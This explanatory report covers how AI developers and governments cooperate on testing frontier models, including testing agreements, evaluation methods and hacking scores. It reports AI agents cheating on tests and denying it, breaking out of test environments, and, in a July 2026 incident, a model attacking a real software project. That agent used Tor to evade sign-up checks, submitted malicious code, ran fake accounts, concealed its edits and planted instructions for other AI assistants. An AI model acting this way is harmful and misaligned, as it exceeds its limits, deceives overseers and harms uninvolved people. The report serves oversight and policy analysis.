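# How AI Developers and Governments Work Together on the Security of Frontier Models

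## Who works with whom on frontier AI security, and why?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build most of them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Over the past three years, such companies have let government scientists test some of their models, often before public release, and have exchanged information with governments about how people misuse the models and how the models go wrong. This cooperation is mostly voluntary in the United States and Britain, but European Union officials can now require it by law.

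Governments care about the security of frontier models because a model's useful and dangerous abilities are largely the same. A model that can help a hospital find flaws in its software can also help an attacker find them and hold the hospital to ransom.

### Weights and safeguards

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied a company's weights could run the model on rented machines, where the company could neither monitor nor stop it. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can easily control a model after that. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese companies increasingly do this.

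Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model for harm. Examples include a model's trained refusal to explain how to make nerve gas and a rule that only vetted security firms may use the model for hacking. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. If the main model starts to write the nerve gas recipe anyway, the classifier cuts the answer off before the user sees it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user who was refused the recipe might get it by asking for it as dialogue in a thriller.

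Classifiers and monitoring run on the company's servers, so they work only on people who use the model through those servers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing.

### Four kinds of security risk

The most familiar risk is misuse, where a person uses the model as a tool to do harm. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2026 that rogue actors were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Safeguards are the main defence, but officials have never had much confidence in them. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), UK ministers conceded that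 existing safeguards could not stop a determined person.

Theft of model weights hurts the developer first. A foreign state that copies the weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model without anyone monitoring it. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Three days later he told the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to help industry secure its data centres and its most advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service, which briefs members of Congress, also pointed out that when companies give federal agencies sensitive details of their models, those agencies' computers become a target too.

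AI agents can also break into systems on their own. An agent is a model that runs commands, opens files and logs in to websites with little supervision. It may get into a computer that nobody told it to attack, so there is no criminal to deter and no jailbreak to block. In 2023 the British government wrote that such a loss of control might happen. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was reporting that agents had recently broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. Ministers were by then working on a response plan. The Cabinet Office explained in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that an incident with agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to.

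The remaining risk lies in what a model discovers. A flaw in software that thousands of hospitals run, or a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method, is dangerous as soon as anyone knows of it, even if the model behaved perfectly and its user is a defender. Taking the model off the market does not help, because people already have the knowledge. The Cabinet Office reported that in two British pilots, frontier AI helped officials find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Each was worth keeping secret until it was fixed. Someone has to confirm each flaw, work out which systems have it and get a fix to them before attackers find it too. Trump's order called for a clearinghouse to do this, with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure as voluntary members.

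### Why neither side can manage alone

To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would really help a terrorist, a chemist at an AI company has to know which details matter, and governments keep many of those details secret. The UK government argued in 2023 that, for this reason, only governments can evaluate models for national security risks. That slightly overstates the case, since companies also test for these dangers, but they do so without the classified record of what real weapons programmes and foreign hackers have achieved.

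Government scientists have no frontier model of their own, far less computing power than the companies, and no logs of what millions of users type. According to the British government, most evaluation of advanced models in 2023 took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results.

Developers and governments work together through testing agreements. The main US partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want these versions because a model that refuses a question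 may still be capable of answering it, and someone who stole the model or found a good jailbreak could get the answer. The government contributes experts from several agencies through a body called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Governments also have powers that no company can acquire. A company can close an intruder's account, but only a prosecutor can bring charges, and Trump's order told the Attorney General to prioritise crimes in which someone uses AI to hack. Governments can also order a ministry to fix a software flaw that a company can only report. The public holds officials responsible when a hospital or water supply fails. The order singled out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for help with cyber defence, including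 access to frontier models where appropriate.

Companies also go through a government because they find it hard to talk to one another. Competition law and the wish to guard trade secrets limit what rival firms can share. The UK government offered its new institute as a trusted go-between.

Developers and governments still have different interests. The Congressional Research Service expected companies that join the US review to work more closely with defence and civilian agencies, but also to face more probing questions about how they design and train their models.

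### From "safety" to "security"

In 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would pursue "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models, share details with the government and follow its guidelines on testing, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). President Biden then issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, on 30 October that year.

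The same week, Britain hosted the first major AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Leaders there agreed that powerful AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", words that Britain's AI Safety Institute repeated a year later. The institute was the summit's most lasting result. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it would work "in lockstep" with an American institute of the same name.

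From the start, British ministers limited their institute to evaluating models, doing research and passing information between companies, governments and academics. It would not regulate, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The American institute, part of NIST, worked in a similar way. In August 2024 it announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology.

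Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The American institute continued to operate, but within five months both institutes had removed "safety" from their names.

Britain moved first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been its focus all along. Their claims were fair for the work on weapons and hacking. But the institute's founding paper of 2023 had listed harms to society, including bias, persuasion and damage to democracy, as one of four priorities for testing,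 and the new remit cut at least part of that work.

Carvao (2025), a commentator at the Harvard Kennedy School, dates the American change to 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In a second article a month later, Carvao wrote that the focus had shifted from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie published for the group.

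Lutnick's list of tasks supports Carson's view of the testing, since CAISI was to keep making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for hacking, biological and chemical risks. Carvao is more accurate about CAISI's purpose, because Lutnick also told CAISI to assess the state of international AI competition and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

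CAISI has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change is only one of wording. The order gives Super Intelligence the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella showed in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI", and a recent assessment on the same page still uses the name CAISI.

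### The public bodies and their powers

Of the six public bodies that matter most, only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a general legal power to make developers give it access to their models. Its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can even have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

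| Body | Role | Powers over AI developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Industry's main contact in government; runs unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks; also assesses foreign models | None to compel; relies on voluntary agreements | NIST |
| National Security Agency, NSA (US) | Intelligence agency within the Defense Department; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their hacking ability | Can designate a model, but the review is voluntary | Federal Register |
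| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (US) | Part of the Department of Homeland Security; protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | None under the order; its binding directives apply to federal agencies | Federal Register |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (US) | White House office for cyber policy; advises the NSA director on designations | None under the order | Federal Register |
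| UK AISI | Tests models, researches risks and develops ways to reduce them | None to compel; relies on voluntary cooperation | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
| EU AI Office | Supervises the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Can demand information and model access, order changes, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model | European Commission |

The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In practice, the Office prefers to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail. Its daily work may therefore look more like that of its British and American counterparts than the table suggests, although companies in these dialogues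 know they could be fined.

In the United States, Trump's order expressly does not authorise licensing or any other compulsory approval before release. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. According to ABC News, CAISI officials have recently begun to report informally to the White House.

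UK AISI has more money but less leverage, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and lie outside British jurisdiction. It moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, when the Prime Minister broke up its old department in July 2026 (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*), but it gained no new legal powers. Its access to models still depends on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that this way of working was under threat. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), reads the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

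## What do the testing agreements commit each side to?

CAISI and UK AISI currently see unreleased models only because the developers agree to show them. Companies and governments usually record these arrangements in a memorandum of understanding, a non-binding document that states what each side intends to do. The British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI does not appear to have published any of its agreements, so outsiders know about them only from press releases and what the companies choose to disclose.

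### The American agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign testing agreements, in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Both sides would also research how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks.

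These terms are loose because NIST did not explain which models count as major or how long before release the institute would get them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were also not legally binding. In a statement quoted by SC Media, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" and said it was important that this happen at the national level.

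CAISI later renegotiated both memoranda, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson confirmed that the two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new terms follow the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions to CAISI.

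Without the texts of the agreements, we can compare only the two announcements. In 2024 the institute mentioned safety risks and safety improvements, while in 2026 NIST mentioned national security, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of the international AI competition. That last aim is new, and it means that officials now want the tests to show how American models compare with foreign ones as well as whether they are dangerous. The 2026 announcement does not mention the British institute, but this may mean little, since Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes at the same time.

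NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is weaker than a duty to supply one every time. When a test is classified, a company whose staff lack security clearances may learn only part of what the evaluators found.

NIST set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce in November 2024, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. A company that signs a testing agreement with a small office in the Commerce Department may therefore also be opening its model to experts from the military and the national laboratories.

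NIST did not break down its figure of more than 40 completed evaluations by company or say how many took place before release. UK AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's written answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. Because NIST counts evaluations and UK AISI counts models, the totals do not show which institute has done more.

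Microsoft gave more detail about its own agreements than NIST did. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* described work with CAISI on adversarial assessments, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. Microsoft and CAISI would build shared datasets and procedures that other testers could repeat. With UK AISI, Microsoft would study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Both agreements cover tests of Microsoft's frontier models, but the company did not say when or at what stage of development it would hand a model over. Much of what it described is joint research, which can go on for years without anyone examining a particular model before its release.

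The May announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering vetting new models before they went on sale. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make such vetting compulsory but could build a voluntary version from tools CAISI and CISA already had. If they are right, agreements like these are roughly as far as the executive branch can go with routine testing unless Congress acts.

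### The British memoranda

The three published British texts are mainly about economic growth and public services, and each has only a short passage on security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed UK AISI at the time, signed them for the government.

The first agreement, in February 2025, was with Anthropic. A single clause in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the company and the department to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI, through Anthropic's existing partnership with UK AISI. The clause does not mention access to models.

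OpenAI's promises, five months later, were more tentative. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the government will work together to understand and reduce security risks, but the specifics are only things this work "may include": a new programme for sharing technical information, possible joint safety research and work on safeguards. The memorandum again contains no promise of access.

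Google DeepMind went furthest. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), signed that December, it agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to share more information on AI's real-world effects, including signs that progress is accelerating. But the parties did not define priority access, so it could mean a model without safeguards two months before release, or an ordinary account on launch day with a higher usage limit.

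All three memoranda are voluntary and expressly not legally binding. Google DeepMind's lasts 36 months, and the other two have no end date. None has a clause on what happens if the department ceases to exist, as it did in July 2026. Since nobody could enforce the memoranda, the omission probably matters less than whether the same people keep working together.

The testing also began well before the memoranda. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI since November 2023. They describe a memorandum "focused on foundational security and safety research", with projects on monitoring a model's written reasoning, the emotional effects of AI and its effects on the economy. The published memorandum also covers schools, laboratories and public services, and gives far less detail on research. There may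 be a second document, or the company may have described only the part that interested its readers. Either way, the published memorandum does not include the practical terms of testing.

In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies. In his reply, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister responsible, named none. He referred the questioner to the published texts and gave examples of current work, including an Anthropic assistant for the government's website. He also said the collaboration had led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix dozens of vulnerabilities each before releasing their models.

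### What an agreement has to settle

Developers and testers both have secrets to protect. A company that supplies an unreleased model reveals its product plans, and a copy without safeguards would be dangerous if someone malicious obtained it. The testers must keep their test questions private, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well on the test without making it safer. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a paragraph on personal data, but none of the three British texts has rules on how to protect models, test questions or results.

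They have no terms on intellectual property either, although joint research can produce valuable intellectual property. Isaac and Larter wrote that Google DeepMind would share "proprietary models, data and ideas" with UK AISI. If a company engineer and a government scientist built a better safety classifier together, the government would want every developer to use it, while the company might prefer to keep it from rivals. The parties may well have settled such questions in separate contracts.

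An agreement also has to settle who may see the results. Developers get feedback, and in the United States the agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce may get it too. According to Tom's Hardware, the AI Action Plan instructed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. A company that lets CAISI examine a model to get advice would want to know whether a regulator could later use the findings against it, but the public documents don't settle this.

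British policy is to publish test results "where possible". In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two months later he used almost the same words about xAI's Grok (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

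There are good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous flaw secret, but confirming that a test took place seems less likely to do harm, particularly once the model is on sale. Under the policy, the public often learns of a test only if the developer mentions it. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that White House officials had also still not released the voluntary testing framework they finished in August.

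### What the agreements do not give

Neither government gets a right to see a model. This is clear from the texts in Britain, and in the United States it follows because CAISI has no power to compel developers, whatever the unpublished terms may be. A developer could withhold a model or send a weaker version without breaking any law on testing. In June 2026, a British minister told Parliament that developers respect UK AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

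Public accounts of these agreements also don't mention a minimum testing time. Time matters because testers usually have to learn how a new model behaves before they can get the most out of it. In three days they may only be able to run ready-made tests, but in several weeks they can build tools for the model, try long tasks and check whether a fix worked. A developer under pressure to launch before a rival has a reason to offer less time, and the testers have little to bargain with. The separate US review has a 30-day window, but it covers only models with advanced hacking ability.

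Developers take on no known duty to act on what the testers find. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements," which leaves the decision with the company. Companies have often acted anyway. NIST (2025) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had made concrete security improvements after CAISI and UK AISI examined their systems. These were probably easy cases, though, since companies want to fix embarrassing flaws that take little work. A duty to act would matter more for a flaw that is hard to fix, such as one that takes months of retraining to remove.

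The testers cannot stop a release. They can warn the developer, and American testers can also warn other parts of their government. If officials then want to keep the model off the market, they need authority from outside the testing agreements.

The companies do not get much certainty either. Anthropic has had a testing agreement since 2024, yet the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. CAISI had no permanent legal standing, according to the same article. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed by May 2026. A later Commerce Secretary could change CAISI's purpose again, as Lutnick did, and ask the companies for new terms.

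The parties can change loose terms quickly. NIST wrote that the agreements were drafted to leave room to respond to rapid progress in AI. A contract with a fixed list of tests from August 2024 would have suited that year's chatbots, but might have been of little use for agents that can break into computers. However, a minimum testing period or a duty to reply to findings in writing would not have gone out of date in the same way, so the need for flexibility does not explain why the public accounts contain neither.

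### Who has signed and who has not

CAISI has announced agreements with five developers, all of them American or American-owned. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google.

| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Agreement with the British government | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Published memorandum, February 2025 | NIST; DSIT |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Published memorandum, July 2025 | NIST; DSIT |
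| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Published memorandum, December 2025 | NIST; DSIT |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | May 2026, known from the company's summary | Microsoft |
| xAI | May 2026 | None known; the minister would not discuss access | NIST; Parallel Parliament |
| Meta | None known; hoped in June 2026 to sign | None known; the minister would not discuss access | Hale; Parallel Parliament |
| Chinese developers | None known | None known | NIST |

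Meta is the most conspicuous absence from the agreements. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for federal review, and that the *New York Times* called Meta the only major American developer still holding out. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026), but as of early December there seems to be no public report that it has. Whether Meta was the only holdout depends on which developers count as major, since Amazon also trains large models and was in neither of CAISI's announcements.

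Meta's position is particularly important because it has published the weights of many of its models. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so testing before release matters much more for these models than for those whose weights are kept private.

CAISI can examine some Chinese models without an agreement, and Axios noted that it has published an evaluation of one developer, DeepSeek. It can download DeepSeek's open models and remove the safeguards itself, but it gets them at the same time as everyone else. If a Chinese developer keeps its weights private, CAISI can only use the public service, where the safeguards are on and the developer can see every question.

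## What happens when a government institute tests a model?

In a typical test, the developer gives the institute a private connection to the model. The testers set tasks for the model and report their findings to the developer. UK AISI has published its methods and scores for several recent models, so we can follow its tests fairly closely.

### What the company hands over

A company can give testers as little as an ordinary customer account. This lets them see what customers will see and check whether known jailbreaks still work. They learn little about the model's abilities, though, because it may refuse tasks it can do.

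To measure a model's ability, testers ask for a version with its safeguards reduced or switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute can disable the developers' hacking classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner.

That version is no use for testing the safeguards, because they have been removed from it. Testers need the product as customers will get it, with every classifier running. It also helps them to know things customers don't, such as which classifier stopped a given request and why. A patient criminal could find the same weaknesses without this information, by trial and error, but testers may have only a few weeks.

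Ideally, testers get access to the model both with and without its safeguards. A jailbreak sometimes makes a model's answers worse, so an attack that gets past every classifier may still produce advice that would fail in a real laboratory. Testers can judge this by comparing the jailbroken model's answer with the unguarded model's.

Other tests assess alignment, which UK AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. These tests examine how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. The institute considers measuring alignment a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring ability, because testers have to find out what a model will do when it gets the chance. Testers rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself as it works.

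Developers can also share internal documents, for example on how they trained the model. UK AISI lacked that information when it tried to explain why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026, so its explanation is partly guesswork.

### Choosing tasks and getting the best out of a model

UK AISI's hacking tests are the best documented. The institute has 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as breaking into websites, attacking encryption and finding flaws in software. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the testers hide a piece of data (the flag) in a computer system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The model either finds the flag or doesn't, so the results are easy to mark.

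A real attacker has to string many such steps together. To test whether a model can do this, UK AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the model starts without passwords and has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery.

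A low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. To avoid this, they give it suitable tools, several attempts and a large allowance of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. This is called elicitation. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models had five attempts at each of the harder short tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. On the ranges, the limit was 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so its score is a minimum, and an attacker with more money could let it run longer.

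The testers also need a baseline to interpret a model's score. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The comparison with humans is weaker because the 20-hour figure for humans is an estimate.

### What the hacking tests found

The British and American institutes first tested unreleased models together in late 2024, when they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They found that o1 performed about as well as comparable models, but better on hacking problems involving cryptography.

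Before April 2025, no model could complete UK AISI's expert tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them and became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

| Model | Expert tasks solved | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | Never | Never | Digital Watch |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | Never | Digital Watch; UK AISI |
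| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 73%; 68.6% in a later comparison | 3 of 10 | Never | UK AISI; Digital Watch |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10; later 3 of 10 | Never | Digital Watch; UK AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | UK AISI |

Small differences in this table mean little. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Mythos Preview's score on the expert tasks changed by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5, so the tests don't show which of the two is better at hacking. The jump from the older pair of models to the newer pair is much more convincing, because it appears in both kinds of test.

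The last row shows a problem with relying on testing before release. A later version of the same Anthropic model completed a range that the earlier version had failed to complete. UK AISI itself concluded that later versions of a model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates. If a company keeps training a model after the testers have finished, the test scores may be out of date by launch day.

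The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because they have no defenders and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. That is still serious, since many real organisations have systems like these.

Repeated testing shows how fast models are getting better at hacking. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that frontier models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute has also found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent models with published weights, hack about as well as closed models released 4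 to 7 months earlier. Testing a closed model therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year's warning before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability.

UK AISI's account of its Mythos Preview test does not mention any change that Anthropic made in response. It advises organisations to install security updates and control who can log in. The lack of a reported change is not very surprising, because a high hacking score does not reveal a fault the company can repair, and the same skill is useful to defenders. The company can still strengthen the safeguards or restrict who gets the model, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a government's score or the company's own tests led to such a decision.

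### What the companies fixed

Tests of safeguards have led more clearly to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two institutes had found. CAISI had discovered two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to control that computer and impersonate the user on other websites, and CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. However, CAISI attacked the product after launch, so the flaws were not caught before release.

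UK AISI concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI changed some of its classifiers and policies in response. Anthropic gave the institutes successive versions of its classifiers, including some it had not yet deployed. One jailbreak the institutes found was general enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of patching it.

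We know about these repairs mainly because the companies chose to describe them, and a company has little reason to publicise a flaw it could not fix. The British minister's claim that "dozens" of vulnerabilities were fixed before release is no easier to check, since we cannot tell from a total how many were serious or whether the fixes held.

CAISI can say more publicly about companies it has no agreement with. In September 2025, it reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The test came too late to affect the release. CAISI has instructions to assess foreign competition, which is a good reason for other testers to repeat the comparison.

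### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 UK AISI found that all five models it checked had cheated on its hacking tests and that most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Within a week of that article, one of the institute's tests had effects outside the test environment.

UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and the developers' hacking classifiers were off. Both conditions were standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time.

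According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, the instructions in some runs mistakenly ruled out the route the designers had intended. This made the challenge very difficult or even impossible to solve within the rules. After its permitted attempts failed, an agent running on Mythos 5 detected that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The agent searched GitHub for the software the machine appeared to be downloading and chose a project whose developers had no connection with the test.

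The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target will install. If the project accepted malicious code, the test machine might download it and give the agent access.

The agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's sign-up checks. It submitted a code change containing malicious code and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files, and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding assistants to follow. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

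The maintainer refused the code. Another member of the public suspected that it was malicious and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. UK AISI admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The institute's security team noticed the Tor traffic through general network monitoring on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

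UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. The model therefore went outside the bounds of the test in about one run in five. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute found no real-world harm, although it acknowledged some limited real-world effects. This is a narrow idea of harm, since strangers who had never heard of the test received malicious files and had to defend their project against fictitious people.

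Both sides accepted some blame. UK AISI wrote that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also pointed out that the faulty instructions could not fully explain the misbehavior, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic at first stressed the testing, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely. By October, Constantin reported, the company was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

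The public could not buy the models in the form UK AISI tested, as the institute emphasised, but invited organisations could get something close. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 for defensive security work without the classifiers it builds into Fable 5, the sibling model it sells to the public.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring agents in real time and reviewed how it designs its tests. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. iTnews reported that the institute had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

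Other testers besides UK AISI have been in this position. Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into real systems during tests in which a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October, agents in a private evaluator's test probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff.

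### Did the model know its targets were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would mostly reflect a confusing test. UK AISI investigated whether it did, with Anthropic's help, and a few researchers at each organization had access to the complete transcripts.

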